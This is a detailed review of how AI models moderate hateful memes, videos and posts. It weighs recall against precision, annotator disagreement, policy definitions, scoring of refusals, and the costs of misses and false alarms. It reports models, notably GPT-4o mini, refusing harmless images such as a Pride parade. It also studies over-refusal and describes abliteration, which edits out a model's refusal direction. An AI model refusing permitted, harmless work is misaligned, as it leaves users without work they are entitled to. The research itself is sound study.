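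The test label changed along with the training labels, so the drop from 75% to 52% alone doesn't show that better training labels made LLaVA less conservative. A fairer comparison tests the version trained on tone and intolerance against the original hateful label. For that test, Herrmann and colleagues publish only accuracy and weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for hateful and neutral memes according to how common each is. Accuracy was 73% for both versions of LLaVA, but weighted F1 was 0.71 for this version and 0.67 for the one trained on the hateful label. About 35% of the test memes were hateful, so an accuracy of 73% and a weighted F1 of 0.71 imply a miss rate between 50% and 63%. The same calculation for Qwen2.5-VL gives a miss rate below about 48%, compared with 58% for the version trained on the hateful label. The new training labels therefore seem to have reduced misses even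 when the test label stayed the same.

The new labels may have had this effect because they were more informative, or because the instructions changed with them. The prompt for the new labels lists stereotyping as a form of intolerance, while the prompt for the hateful label includes a "direct or indirect attack" and leaves the model to determine whether a stereotype counts as one.

Fine-tuning on the hateful label probably made LLaVA more conservative. Before training, both open models had an accuracy of 68% and a weighted F1 of 0.68 on that label. Because 35% of the memes were hateful, models with these scores can have missed at most about 55% of the hateful ones, assuming that they always gave a valid answer. After training, LLaVA's accuracy was five points higher, but it missed 75% of hateful memes. Qwen2.5-VL missed 58% after training, which is close enough to the earlier maximum that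 training may have changed little. LLaVA may have become more conservative because most of the training memes were neutral, so "neutral" is usually the right answer when a meme is unclear. But intolerant memes were about as rare as hateful ones, so this can't explain the difference between the labels.

The results for Qwen2.5-VL need more caution than those for LLaVA. Its error rates for intolerance imply an accuracy of about 81%, but Herrmann and colleagues give 76% for the model trained on tone and intolerance. The 81% matches the accuracy of a third version, trained on all three labels, so the 36% error rate may come from that version, or it may have been calculated without the answers that the researchers couldn't read as a label. Qwen's training was also unstable. Over five runs on the hateful label, an average of 15% of its validation answers were unusable.

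Training on all three labels gave the best overall results. Qwen2.5-VL then reached 82% accuracy on the hateful label, slightly above GPT-5.1's 80%.

### Misses that annotators dispute

Agreement between annotators limits how many apparent misses can be disputed labels. For the Arabic memes, a kappa of 0.91 means that two annotators disagreed about whether roughly 4% of the memes were hateful, or about 40 of the 1,000 test memes. Gemini-2.5-pro missed 183 hateful memes and Gemini-3.5-flash missed 302. Even if each model's misses included every disputed meme, most of the misses would be memes that the annotators agreed on.

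Annotator disagreement could explain a larger share of the misses for the intolerance label. Herrmann and colleagues' two expert annotators agreed on 90% of memes, with a kappa of 0.78, but the third annotator, a trained non-expert, agreed with one expert on only 67% of memes and with the other on 69%. At the experts' rate, they would have disagreed on about 40 of the 407 test memes. LLaVA missed around 80 intolerant memes, so such disagreements could in principle account for half of them.

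High raw agreement can also be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. In *AnimalFarm* (2026), a study of AI-generated hateful images with anthropomorphic characters, two annotators gave the same answer for 96% of images, but Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.56. The annotators disagreed mostly about ambiguous cues, such as color or an animal's clothing, and rarely about explicit props, such as a noose. A third annotator settled each dispute and chose "hateful" in 66% of cases. A model that labeled one of those hateful images "not hateful", as the outvoted annotator did, would be scored as having missed it.

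For text, annotators disagree most about whether a post is hateful or merely offensive. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found that this distinction accounted for 42.6% of all annotator disagreement in HateXplain. Annotators disagreed about 68% of the offensive posts, compared with 36% of the normal ones. Two classifiers trained on the dataset were over 22 percentage points less accurate on disputed posts than on posts where the annotators agreed.

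Cultural differences also make memes harder to label consistently. Kmainasi and colleagues cite a study in which annotators from five countries agreed on 74% of labels, and those from the United States and India agreed on 67%. The annotators of the Arabic memes were all native speakers who followed the same guidelines, which helps explain why they agreed so closely. People elsewhere might label the same memes differently.

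Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, suggest a different way to score contested labels. They used 300 posts that TikTok had removed, all about a German state election. Annotators agreed well on whether a post was political (alpha 0.81) but poorly on whether it was intolerant (0.48). For questions with an alpha below 0.667, they run each model five times and compare its share of "yes" answers with the share of annotators who said yes, instead of taking a majority vote. They measure the difference with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the two shares, so lower is better.

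Suppose three of five annotators call a video intolerant and the model never does. Under a majority-vote label, this is a complete miss. The Brier score (lower is better) is 0.6² = 0.36, and it would be 0.04 if only one annotator had called the video intolerant. On intolerance, mid-sized models did better than the largest ones. Qwen2.5-VL scored 0.12 with 7 billion parameters and 0.20 with 72 billion, and Gemma 3 scored 0.17 with 12 billion and 0.31 with 27 billion.

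But this method doesn't show whether a model is conservative. If most annotators label most posts "not hateful", a model that always predicts "not hateful" will get a good Brier score. The score also squares each difference, so it doesn't show whether the predictions were too low or too high. A simpler check is to calculate recall separately for the items that every annotator called hateful. If a model detects most of those and misses mainly the disputed ones, its low overall recall is less of a concern.

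### Policies that make the cautious answer correct

Even when annotators agree, they may be applying a broader rule than the operator needs. In the earlier example, a model flags 20 posts with open slurs and misses 80 that attack a group by hint or joke. Its recall is 20% if the policy covers implicit hate, but 100% if the policy covers only open slurs and threats, in which case flagging the other 80 would be a mistake.

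Definitions of hate speech differ in what they cover. The United Nations counts as hate speech any communication that attacks people, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of who they are. *Explain the Flag* (2026) notes that legal definitions are often limited to explicit incitement to violence. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, compared 20 definitions from research, platforms, official bodies and chatbots. Nearly all included a target and some kind of harmful content, but only some specified that hate can be implicit. Some also made exceptions, such as for attacks on a person's ideas or opinions.

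The Hateful Memes label leaves out most political hostility. Of the memes that Herrmann and colleagues' annotators marked as racist, 92% were originally labeled "hateful", compared with 35% of memes that denied the legitimacy of political opponents or called for their elimination. A model that answers "neutral" to one of these political memes will usually match the original label but contradict the intolerance label.

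Labels can also differ from the written rules within one dataset. Kmainasi and colleagues' Arabic guidelines include social class among the protected characteristics, but the English ones don't. Yet the English guidelines give belittling "peasants" as an example of hate, and one of the memes shown as hateful mocks feminists, described there as an ideological or social movement. A model that applied the English list literally could reasonably label both as not hateful. High agreement between annotators wouldn't reveal this problem, because they can all apply the same unwritten rule. It is unclear how many of the 337 hateful test memes fall outside the written list.

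The scope of a definition affects how models label content, at least for text. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) had language models label toxic comments using definitions taken from other datasets. They measured bias as the share of comments a model flagged minus the share the dataset's annotators had flagged. Two narrow definitions, which required an attack on a group's identity, produced biases of −7 and −12 percentage points. The broadest, which covered any disruptive behavior in online games, produced a bias of +13 points. On comments from Fox News, accuracy ranged from 62% to 78% depending on the definition.

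The models' stated confidence was not a useful sign of a mismatch. It averaged between 85% and 91% whichever definition they received, and was highest with one of the narrow ones. A model that correctly applies the wrong policy can therefore be very sure that a post isn't hateful.

Yet adding a definition doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. Casanova and colleagues found that better instructions or examples corrected only 35% of the errors models made when given just the label's name, and only 21% of those made with over 90% confidence. One of the narrow definitions gave slightly higher accuracy than the datasets' own definitions (82.6% against 82.0%), perhaps because it was closer to how the models already classified toxicity or to how annotators had actually labelled the comments.

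A more detailed definition doesn't have a consistent effect either. When Melis and colleagues tried different definitions on three small language models, extra detail sometimes reduced misses and sometimes mainly reduced false alarms. It helped most with fine distinctions such as implicit hate. In *To Jev or Not?* (2026), adding one general definition changed macro F1 by between −8.3 and +23.6 points, depending on the model and dataset. That definition told models to consider the whole post but also not to "invent an unclear target", which could make them more cautious about hints. None of the datasets had been labelled under it, so a lower score didn't necessarily mean a model had applied it badly.

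An operator can find out which kind of miss it has by giving annotators its own policy and a sample of the missed items, without the original labels. The annotators then decide whether each item breaks a rule and, if so, which one. If they clear most of the sample, the benchmark was stricter than the policy and the model's caution was justified. If they can point to a rule against stereotypes or demeaning jokes, the model is missing hate that the operator wants to find.

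## Refusals and provider safety filters

In a refusal, the model or its provider's filter declines to process an item and returns no label. Some hateful posts stay up as a result. Researchers can score a refused item as a miss, score it as a correct flag or leave it out, and their choice can determine whether the model looks conservative.

### Blocked, declined or answered

A hateful meme can end up without the label "hateful" in three ways:

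- The provider's filter blocks the request, and the operator receives an error code. Gemini's code is "PROHIBITED_CONTENT".
- The model itself declines and writes something like "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that" instead of a label.
- The model answers "not hateful", perhaps because it requires a lot of evidence before flagging anything.

Only the third is a prediction. Lowering a threshold might recover some of those memes, but it can't recover a meme whose request was blocked, because a blocked request has no score.

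Technical failures can look like refusals in the results. Saffari and Pierri report that, of their 300 labelled TikTok videos, Qwen's provider rejected 14 because the files were too large, and GPT-4o-mini didn't process 15 because the account had reached its credit limit. They call all of these "provider-side refusals" in their table, although neither problem was related to the videos' content.

Error codes are easy to count, but a refusal written as ordinary text is harder to detect. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) treats a response as a refusal if it contains "I cannot", "I can't" or "I'm not able", or if it is shorter than 50 characters. The study exempted one-character ratings from the length rule because they would otherwise have counted as refusals. The rule would also misclassify the answer "Not hateful", so a moderation test would need a different one. The phrase rule could misclassify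 an answer that quotes a meme containing "I can't".

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) instead used a second language model to check each response twice for a refusal, and counted one if either check found it. The models being studied had been asked to edit social media posts, some of them hateful. Models sometimes refuse even when the task is to make a hateful post harmless, a problem that *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) examines.

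### Three ways to score the same answers

Suppose a test has 100 hateful posts and 900 harmless ones. A model refuses to classify 40 of the hateful posts and 20 of the harmless ones. Of the rest, it flags 45 hateful posts, misses the other 15, and wrongly flags 5 harmless ones.

| Treatment of the 60 refusals | Recall | Precision | Misses / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped from the test | 45/60 = 75% | 45/50 = 90% | 15 / 5 |
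| Counted as "not hateful" | 45/100 = 45% | 45/50 = 90% | 55 / 5 |
| Counted as "hateful" | 85/100 = 85% | 85/110 = 77% | 15 / 25 |

The model looks strongly conservative in the second row and leans towards false alarms in the third, although its output is the same.

The right row depends on what happens to refused posts. They count as misses if they stay up and as flags if the system removes them automatically. If they go to human reviewers, they are neither, but they add to the reviewers' work. Results that leave out refusals show how the model judges the posts it answers, which is useful for studying its caution but can badly overstate how much hate the whole system catches. Readers can calculate all three rows if a study reports the number of refusals separately for hateful and harmless posts.

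Dropping refusals also makes models hard to compare, because each may refuse different items. In *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026), which tested how well models predict the emotions that images evoke, GPT-4.1 blocked only sexually explicit images, while Gemini 2.5 Flash also blocked gore, such as mutilated bodies and animal carcasses. The researchers re-scored every model on the images that remained. This made the comparison fairer but removed some of the most explicit images, which a moderation test would need to keep.

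### GPT-4o mini and 144 refused memes

The choice of scoring has a large effect in *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (Selvanayagam and Kurti, 2025). Selvanayagam and Kurti gave GPT-4o mini 500 memes from the Hateful Memes Challenge, with a definition of hate and instructions to reason in five steps before answering. Of the 487 usable responses, 144 were refusals and 343 were answers.

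| | Scored "not hateful" | Scored "hateful" |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless memes | 258 | 104 |
| Hateful memes | 12 | 113 |

This table is headed "Confusion Matrix (Excluding Refusals)" in the paper, but its four numbers add up to 487, not 343. According to an appendix, Selvanayagam and Kurti counted every refusal as "hateful" because they assumed that the filters respond to content that breaks the rules on hate speech. The 217 memes in the right-hand column are therefore 144 refusals and 73 memes that the model actually called hateful.

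With this scoring, recall is 90% and precision is 52%. Selvanayagam and Kurti conclude that the model flags aggressively, but about two-thirds of those flags are refusals.

They don't report how many of the refused memes were hateful, though the table sets limits. At most 113 can have been, because only 113 hateful memes are in the right-hand column. At least 40 must have been, because that column has only 104 harmless memes to account for the 144 refusals. The possible results vary widely between those limits:

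| Hateful memes among the refusals | Precision of the 73 "hateful" answers | Recall, refusals dropped | Recall, refusals counted as "not hateful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (minimum) | 100% | 86% | 58% |
| 72 (half) | 56% | 77% | 33% |
| 113 (maximum) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last row is very unlikely, since it would mean that every "hateful" answer was wrong. The first row can't be exactly right, because the paper describes two harmless memes that the model answered and called hateful. One was a satire about "white guilt", and the other paired a picture of a Native American with the text "bank took your house?"

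Whatever the true number is, the model refused at least 31 harmless memes, so it refused too much. It answered "not hateful" for only 12 of the 125 hateful memes, so caution in its answers explains few of the potential misses. But if a platform left refused memes up, it would miss at least 52 of the 125, mostly because of refusals.

Chowdhury and colleagues measured a recall of only 51% for the same model on the same benchmark. Their less detailed prompt may explain much of the gap, but different handling of refusals could also contribute.

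#### What triggered the refusals

Selvanayagam and Kurti then sent the image from each refused meme on its own and asked the model to analyse it. The model refused 72 of these images, so they attributed those refusals to the image and the other 72 to the text. They infer that separate image and text filters block memes before the model can process the image and text together.

The test doesn't establish that the text alone caused all 72 "textual" refusals. It never included the text without the picture, so some refusals may have come from the combination of the two, or from the request to judge whether a meme was hateful. The study also doesn't report sending the same meme twice, which would show how often a refusal was due to chance. And a refusal such as "I'm sorry, I can't assist" could come from the model itself rather than a separate filter.

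The examples suggest more than one cause. Refused images included Adolf Hitler, Leonardo DiCaprio and the television presenter Bear Grylls, so the model may sometimes have been avoiding comment on recognisable people. It also refused a neutral picture of a Pride parade and one of Ethiopian Jews. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a mechanism that could explain those two refusals. A model trained to refuse harmful requests also learns to associate refusal with harmless features of those requests, and later refuses innocent requests that share them. If hateful training examples often mention a minority group, mentioning the group may be enough to trigger a refusal. The paper concerns text, so applying its findings to pictures is a guess.

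### What Gemini blocked on TikTok

Refusals were much rarer in the TikTok audit. Gemini's filter blocked 64 of about 5,300 videos when Saffari and Pierri sent eight frames with text, and 57 when they sent the full video, or about 1.1% overall.

Gemini blocked some categories of video more often than others. Saffari and Pierri could infer a category for 23 of the 64 blocked videos from the search terms that had led to them. Gemini blocked about 4.8% of the videos from searches for nudity, 2.6% for sexually suggestive content and 0.7% for shocking content. Saffari and Pierri therefore warn that their figures under-count the most explicit harms. Hate was not one of the seven categories they searched for, so the audit has no refusal rate for it.

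They also checked how much the missing answers could matter by counting every blocked or unreadable response first as harmful and then as harmless. Italy's harm rate, reported as 35.5%, ranged from 35.0% to 36.5%. The ranges for France and Sweden were about two points wide. Refusals could hardly change the overall rates, though they could still distort the rate for a rare category such as nudity.

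Saffari and Pierri link Gemini's conservative results on the labelled videos to a bias in its safety layer "toward refusing rather than mislabeling sensitive content". But Gemini answered for 290 of the videos, including 100 of the 102 harmful ones, and it labelled 48 of those 100 "not harmful". Counting the two harmful videos it didn't answer for as misses would lower recall only from 52% to 51%. The audit didn't test whether safety training had made "not harmful" answers more likely.

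A refusal rate measured on one model or task is a poor predictor of the rate on another. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) recorded refusal rates of 3.9% for GPT-4.1 and 1.2% for GPT-5 on text about social issues. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on three tasks, including classifying offensive text, and found that the choice of model significantly affected needless refusals, especially when the content was sensitive.

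### Does safety training make models reluctant to say "hateful"?

Some researchers suspect that training models to avoid harmful output also makes them less likely to call content hateful. The opposite effect is equally plausible, since "hateful" may be the safer answer for a model trained to treat sensitive subjects as dangerous. Selvanayagam and Kurti blame safety measures for too many flags, while Saffari and Pierri link them to too few. Neither pair compared their model with a version that lacked those measures.

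*Diagnosing Hate Speech Classification* (Yang, 2024) explicitly argues that a model's reluctance can contribute to missed labels. Yang trained a simple classifier on text representations from NV-Embed-v2, a model built on Mistral-7B. The classifier was 94% accurate but missed some short comments with obvious racial slurs, which Yang attributes partly to "self-censorship" in Mistral. As evidence, Yang reports that Mistral answered with the euphemism "N-word" when asked for the most offensive slur against Black people. That shows a reluctance to write the slur, which is different from an inability to recognise it. The answer also came from Mistral's instruction-following version, so it can't show what the model was like before it was trained to follow instructions.

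#### Comparing models with and without safety training

*Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2026) comes closer to a direct test. It compares heavily safety-trained language models with "uncensored" ones on explicit and implicit hate speech in text. The safety-trained models were more accurate (69.0% against 64.1%). A preprint (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2025) had reported a much larger gap (78.7% against 64.1%).

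This finding counts against the idea that safety training generally ruins hate detection. It doesn't settle whether safety training lowers recall, because accuracy alone can't show that. Selvaganapathy and Nasim also caution against attributing the results to safety training alone, since the models they compared differ in other ways as deployed products.

A cleaner method is to compare a model with an edited copy of itself. In "abliteration", researchers find a direction in the model's internal activity associated with refusal, then edit the weights to remove it. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) applied this to four large models and used GPT-5-mini to judge which version answered harmless but sensitive-sounding questions more helpfully. Compared with the edited versions, the originals generally lost more helpfulness in other languages, including Arabic, than in English.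 Refusals explained little of the loss on two of the three question sets. Even when both versions answered, the original tended to give less information.

*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) found a similar effect on court texts. Evaluators judged that a Llama model had toned down the content in 12.3% of its summaries, compared with 3.7% for the abliterated version. In translation, the rate was close to zero for both versions.

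These experiments make the reluctance hypothesis more plausible because they show that refusal training can soften what a model writes without producing an open refusal. But neither experiment measured hate labels, and a model that avoids repeating an insult in a summary can still answer "true" when asked whether the insult is hateful. The effect may also depend heavily on the task, since the rate on translation was near zero.

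#### Safety-trained models that flag too much

Some widely used chat models raise many false alarms about hate, which suggests that safety training doesn't always make models reluctant to apply the label. *Don't Go To Extremes* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) found that Mixtral and the chat version of Llama 2 often labelled harmless text hateful when it mentioned a minority group or a sensitive topic. One example was a news line about vandals targeting the home of Black women in Maryland. On one dataset, Mixtral's recall exceeded its precision by 20 to 50 percentage points, depending on the prompt. GPT-3.5 was more balanced. These models are old, but newer ones make the same kind of error. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a language model used to label text marked 748 non-hateful texts as hateful and 270 hateful ones as non-hateful.

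GPT-4o missed most of the Reddit comments that moderators had removed, but it also raises false alarms. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) counted 3,122 false alarms among 4,264 comments that contained offensive words, and 1,080 among 13,605 comments from the same dataset that did not. When the researchers instead asked GPT-4o to rate the comments without offensive words, raising the cut-off from 3 to 4 reduced false alarms from 2,667 to 412. GPT-4o's safety training was the same throughout, so the question and the cut-off evidently have a large effect on its errors.

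Some moderation systems wrongly flag harmless uses of a word and miss hateful uses of the same word. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested systems on slurs that members of the targeted group have reclaimed. The systems tended to treat reclaimed uses as hateful or toxic, yet they gave many derogatory uses, especially of "the b-word", hate scores near zero. A general bias for or against the label "hateful" can't explain both errors, but dependence on surface cues could.

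Prompts can also make models more cautious without retraining. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) assigned text and multimodal models personas with different political positions. Overall accuracy barely changed, but personas from one quadrant of the political map usually had the highest precision and low recall. The study describes these personas as reluctant to label content harmful without strong evidence.

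The claim that safety training causes under-flagging is therefore a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is mixed. A simple version of it also has trouble explaining the results for Qwen3-VL-235B on video, where the model rarely flagged extremism but flagged violence far too often. Safety training would have to reduce flagging of extremism without doing the same for violence.

Open models allow a better test. Researchers could run Qwen3-VL-8B and an abliterated copy on the Arabic memes with the same prompt, and count flags, "not hateful" answers and refusals separately for hateful and harmless memes. If the copy flagged more memes but distinguished hateful from harmless ones equally well, refusal training would be a likely cause of the original's conservative predictions. If its answers barely changed, other parts of safety training could still be responsible, because abliteration targets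 only refusal. Testing those parts would require versions of the same model saved before and after safety training.

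## The cost of missed hate and of false alarms

Whether conservative prediction is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does, how common hate is, and what happens to a post after the system flags it. Suppose two systems check 10,000 posts, of which 200 are hateful. System A is conservative, with 95% precision and 20% recall, while System B has 50% precision and 80% recall.

| | System A | System B |
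|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts caught | 40 | 160 |
| Hateful posts missed | 160 | 40 |
| False alarms | 2 | 160 |

B catches 120 more hateful posts than A but raises 158 more false alarms, so B is better overall if a miss is more than 158/120, or about 1.3, times as bad as a false alarm. For an operator who considers the two errors equally bad, A is better because it makes 162 errors to B's 200. If a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, A's errors are as bad as 322 false alarms and B's are as bad as 240.

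### Rare hate and the price of review

If hate becomes rarer and both systems keep their miss and false positive rates, B catches fewer hateful posts but still raises about 160 false alarms, because nearly all the posts are harmless either way.

| Hateful posts per 10,000 | A: caught / false alarms | B: caught / false alarms | B's precision | B costs less if a miss costs more than | Extra reviews per extra hateful post B finds |
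|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 / 2 | 800 / 147 | 84% | 0.24 false alarms | 1.2 |
| 200 | 40 / 2 | 160 / 160 | 50% | 1.3 false alarms | 2.3 |
| 29 | 6 / 2 | 23 / 163 | 12% | 9.2 false alarms | 10 |
| 10 | 2 / 2 | 8 / 163 | 5% | 27 false alarms | 28 |

The row with 29 hateful posts matches the average share of hateful tweets that *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) found across eight languages. On a benchmark where half the items are hateful, B would be the better choice even if a miss were only 3% as bad as a false alarm. A system that looks clearly better on such a benchmark may therefore be a poor choice for a real platform.

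The last column applies when a person checks every flag before the platform acts. If reviewers are always right, a false alarm takes up only their time, but correct flags take time too. Tonneau and colleagues assume that a moderator reviews 100 tweets an hour and earns $20 an hour for English tweets, or 20 cents per review. Each extra hateful post that B finds would then cost about 46 cents if 2% of posts were hateful, $2 at the Twitter average and $5.60 if only one post in 1,000 were hateful. Having three people review each flagged post triples these costs.

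Reviewers can also run out of time. If a platform has a million posts a day and 2% are hateful, B sends 32,000 of them to review, which takes 40 people reading 800 posts each. Ten reviewers reading the flagged posts in random order would get through a quarter of them and find about 4,000 hateful posts. A also finds about 4,000, but it flags only 4,200 posts, which takes five or six people to review. B's higher recall is useful only if there are enough reviewers, or if they can use its scores to read the posts most likely to be hateful first.

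### What a missed post costs

Tonneau and colleagues cite research linking online hate and social media to worse mental health, attacks on refugees in Germany and the genocide of the Rohingya in Myanmar. Such research can't estimate the harm from one missed post. That harm also varies widely, and missing one widely shared post can do more harm than missing hundreds that nobody sees. In Tonneau and colleagues' sample, about two-thirds of the hateful tweets got no likes, replies or shares in the first ten minutes, while 11% of them got 80% of all the engagement.

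The case for recall is especially strong when the users are children. Yang and colleagues argue that filters for children must put recall first, though they don't test the effects of doing otherwise. Saffari and Pierri's TikTok audit gives some idea of children's exposure. They registered accounts as 13-year-olds and searched for words such as "nudity", "casino" and "drugs" in the local language. Gemini flagged 37% to 43% of the results as harmful, depending on the country. Between 24% and 35% of all results fell into categories that TikTok restricts to adults. The prompt gave the goal as keeping minors from seeing harmful content, yet Gemini made twice as many misses as false alarms in the labelled sample.

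A miss is also harder to correct than a false alarm when the model works as a first filter. Reviewers can overturn a wrong flag, but they never see a post that the filter lets through. If A is the filter, even perfect reviewers will catch only 20% of the hate.

User reports can recover some missed hate if the platform acts on them. In January and February 2026, researchers at the ADL, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, reported 150 Instagram accounts and 103 posts that they considered hateful or extremist. Instagram removed 7% of them, according to Israel National News. The ADL chose the items and decided which broke the rules, so the figure may not represent user reports in general.

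### What a false alarm costs

If B removes posts automatically, it deletes one harmless post for every hateful one. Some of those harmless posts will come from the people hate speech rules are supposed to protect. Tests have found that moderation systems often treat reclaimed slurs as hateful. In January 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported Meta's plan to loosen its restrictions and wrote that Meta's automated flagging had caused many mistakes, reportedly including heavy censorship of LGBTQ+ content (EFF, 2025).

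False alarms can also affect counter-speech, because people who condemn a hateful remark often quote it. Tonneau and colleagues looked at non-hateful tweets that classifiers had given very high hate scores. Many were rude without attacking a protected group, and others quoted or mentioned hate without expressing it. A system that removes such posts can silence someone describing racism they have experienced.

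Appeals undo only some of these errors, and where there are no appeals, every false alarm is permanent. Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* reports that Meta's quarterly actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled to 66.6 million in late 2024. The number of appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. This suggests that Meta was removing more harmless content, but it doesn't show how much, because many people never appeal and some groups appeal less than others.

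The free speech group FIRE argues that automated flagging will always produce false positives and that human review is therefore critical. This is a good argument against letting a system like B remove posts automatically, but a weaker one against using B to choose posts for review, where false positives mainly waste reviewers' time.

### Removing, demoting or reviewing

An operator can use different thresholds for different actions. Suppose A and B are the same model at a high and a low threshold, so that B flags everything A does. The operator could automatically remove the 42 posts that A flags and send the other 278 that B flags to reviewers. If the reviewers made no mistakes, the platform would remove 160 of the 200 hateful posts, as many as B flags, and only two harmless ones, the same two that A flags.

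Demotion, which means showing a post to fewer people, makes both errors matter less. If it prevents half the harm of a hateful post and does a quarter of the damage that removal would do to a harmless one, B's 120 extra catches count as 60 and its 158 extra false alarms as about 40. B then does less harm overall once a miss is worth more than 0.66 false alarms, compared with 1.3 for removal. The real proportions are unknown, and users may find demotion harder to notice and contest than removal.

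The right balance can also differ by label. Yang and colleagues suggest favoring precision for misinformation, to avoid censoring too much, and recall for violent or extremist content. This is their judgement, not an experimental result, and others could reasonably want high recall for dangerous medical claims, for example. A model's defaults can fit such a policy badly. In their test, Qwen3-VL-235B was as cautious about labelling extremism as it was about labelling misinformation.

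### A day of tweets

Tonneau and colleagues drew their data from Twitter rather than a benchmark, starting with all 375 million public tweets from a 24-hour period in September 2022, before Elon Musk bought the company. They sampled 540,000 tweets across eight languages and four countries where English dominates. Three native speakers labelled each tweet under Twitter's policy on hateful conduct. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50 for sorting tweets into hateful, offensive and neutral.

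On average, 0.29% of tweets were hateful and 0.025% were violent hate. There were about 225,000 hateful tweets a day in the eight languages, and a typical user would have seen one roughly every two days.

Five months later, 20.4% of the hateful tweets were gone, including any that users had deleted themselves. Twitter's recall was therefore no better than A's. Harmless tweets disappeared almost as often, so this wasn't conservative moderation. After adjusting for language and features of the tweet, Tonneau and colleagues estimated that being hateful raised a tweet's chance of removal by only 2.6 percentage points, and the true effect could have been zero. In a model comparing several kinds of content, the increase was 29 points for scams and 17 for adult content.

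#### Poor flags and useful rankings

Tonneau and colleagues then tested whether automated detection could have done better. In each of eight languages, they compared several widely used open classifiers with Perspective API, a commercial tool that scores text for toxicity, and Perspective did best in all of them. They measured performance by average precision, which averages precision over all recall levels. A random ranking would score about 0.003, the share of tweets that are hateful. Perspective scored 0.31 in French, 0.28 in Spanish, 0.11 in English and 0.02 in Turkish. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any language.

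GPT-5.1, given only instructions, had high recall but very low precision, the opposite of conservative prediction. The prompt may have contributed, because it counted "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group as hate, while the annotators' definition required a direct attack or a call for violence.

Perspective was bad at deciding which tweets were hateful, but it ranked them fairly well. About half of all hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. Only about one tweet in 22 in that group would be hateful, so automatic removal would mostly take down tweets that weren't. But a reviewer checking the group would find hate about 16 times as often as in a random sample.

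Catching more of the hate requires reviewing far more tweets. *HateDay* (2024) estimated that reviewing the top-scoring 1% of tweets would catch only 20% to 40% of the hate in most languages and countries. Catching more than 80% would require reviewing at least 10% of all tweets. *NaijaHate* (2024) found that on Nigerian Twitter, reviewing 1% of tweets, or about 9,200 a day, would catch 60% of the hate, but raising that to 76% would take ten times as many reviews. At 800 reviews per person per day, the number of reviewers needed would rise from 12 to 115.

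#### How many reviewers it would take

Tonneau and colleagues simulated a system in which moderators review the highest-ranked tweets first. The number of tweets they can review each day is

reviews = moderators × tweets per hour × hours per day / reviewers per tweet

If a moderator reviews 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day, and three people review each tweet, each moderator adds about 267 reviewed tweets a day. The simulation ranked tweets by their hate score multiplied by the logarithm of one plus their early engagement, so tweets that attracted attention moved up the queue. It measured success by the share of engagement with hate that moderation would prevent.

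Moderation at the staffing levels Twitter had reported would have prevented an average of 24.5% of engagement with hate across the six languages with staffing figures. The share prevented was reasonably high in English, French and German, but close to zero in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese.

| Goal, all eight languages | Reviewers per tweet | Moderators needed | Share of Twitter's 2021 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
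| Prevent 80% of engagement with hate | 1 | 7,222 | 2.6% |
| Prevent 80% of engagement with hate | 3 | 21,665 | 7.9% |
| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 1 | 8,885 | 5.5% |
| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 3 | 26,654 | 16.6% |

Preventing most of the engagement costs about half as much as reviewing most of the tweets. An operator with a limited budget may therefore do better by aiming for high recall on posts that are spreading rather than on all posts.

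Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate persists because of how platforms spend their money, not because of technical limits. The simulation supports this for English and German. Preventing 80% of engagement with hate would cost 1.3% of revenue for English and about $21 million a year for German. The conclusion is less convincing for Arabic and Turkish, where poor detection drives up the cost.

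The simulation is also optimistic because it uses engagement from the first ten minutes to rank the tweets, then counts that same engagement as prevented by moderation. In practice, moderators can prevent only later engagement, which early engagement predicts imperfectly. The estimates also assume that reviewers recognise every hateful tweet they see, and they leave out the costs of management, training and software. On the other hand, three reviews per tweet is probably more than most platforms would pay for.

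The study covers only text. Memes and videos take longer to review, and a multimodal model would have to output scores as well as labels to support this kind of triage.

### Meta's choice of precision

In January 2025, Meta decided to accept more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that automated filters would focus on illegal and severe violations, and that Meta would act on lesser ones only after a user reported them. Meta would also require "much higher confidence" before its filters removed content. He called this a trade-off and said Meta would "catch less bad stuff".

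According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company was removing millions of items a day in December 2024 and estimated that one or two in ten removals were mistakes. It then turned off some automated systems, raised the thresholds of others and sometimes required several layers of review. Mistakes in the United States had halved by the end of March, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%.

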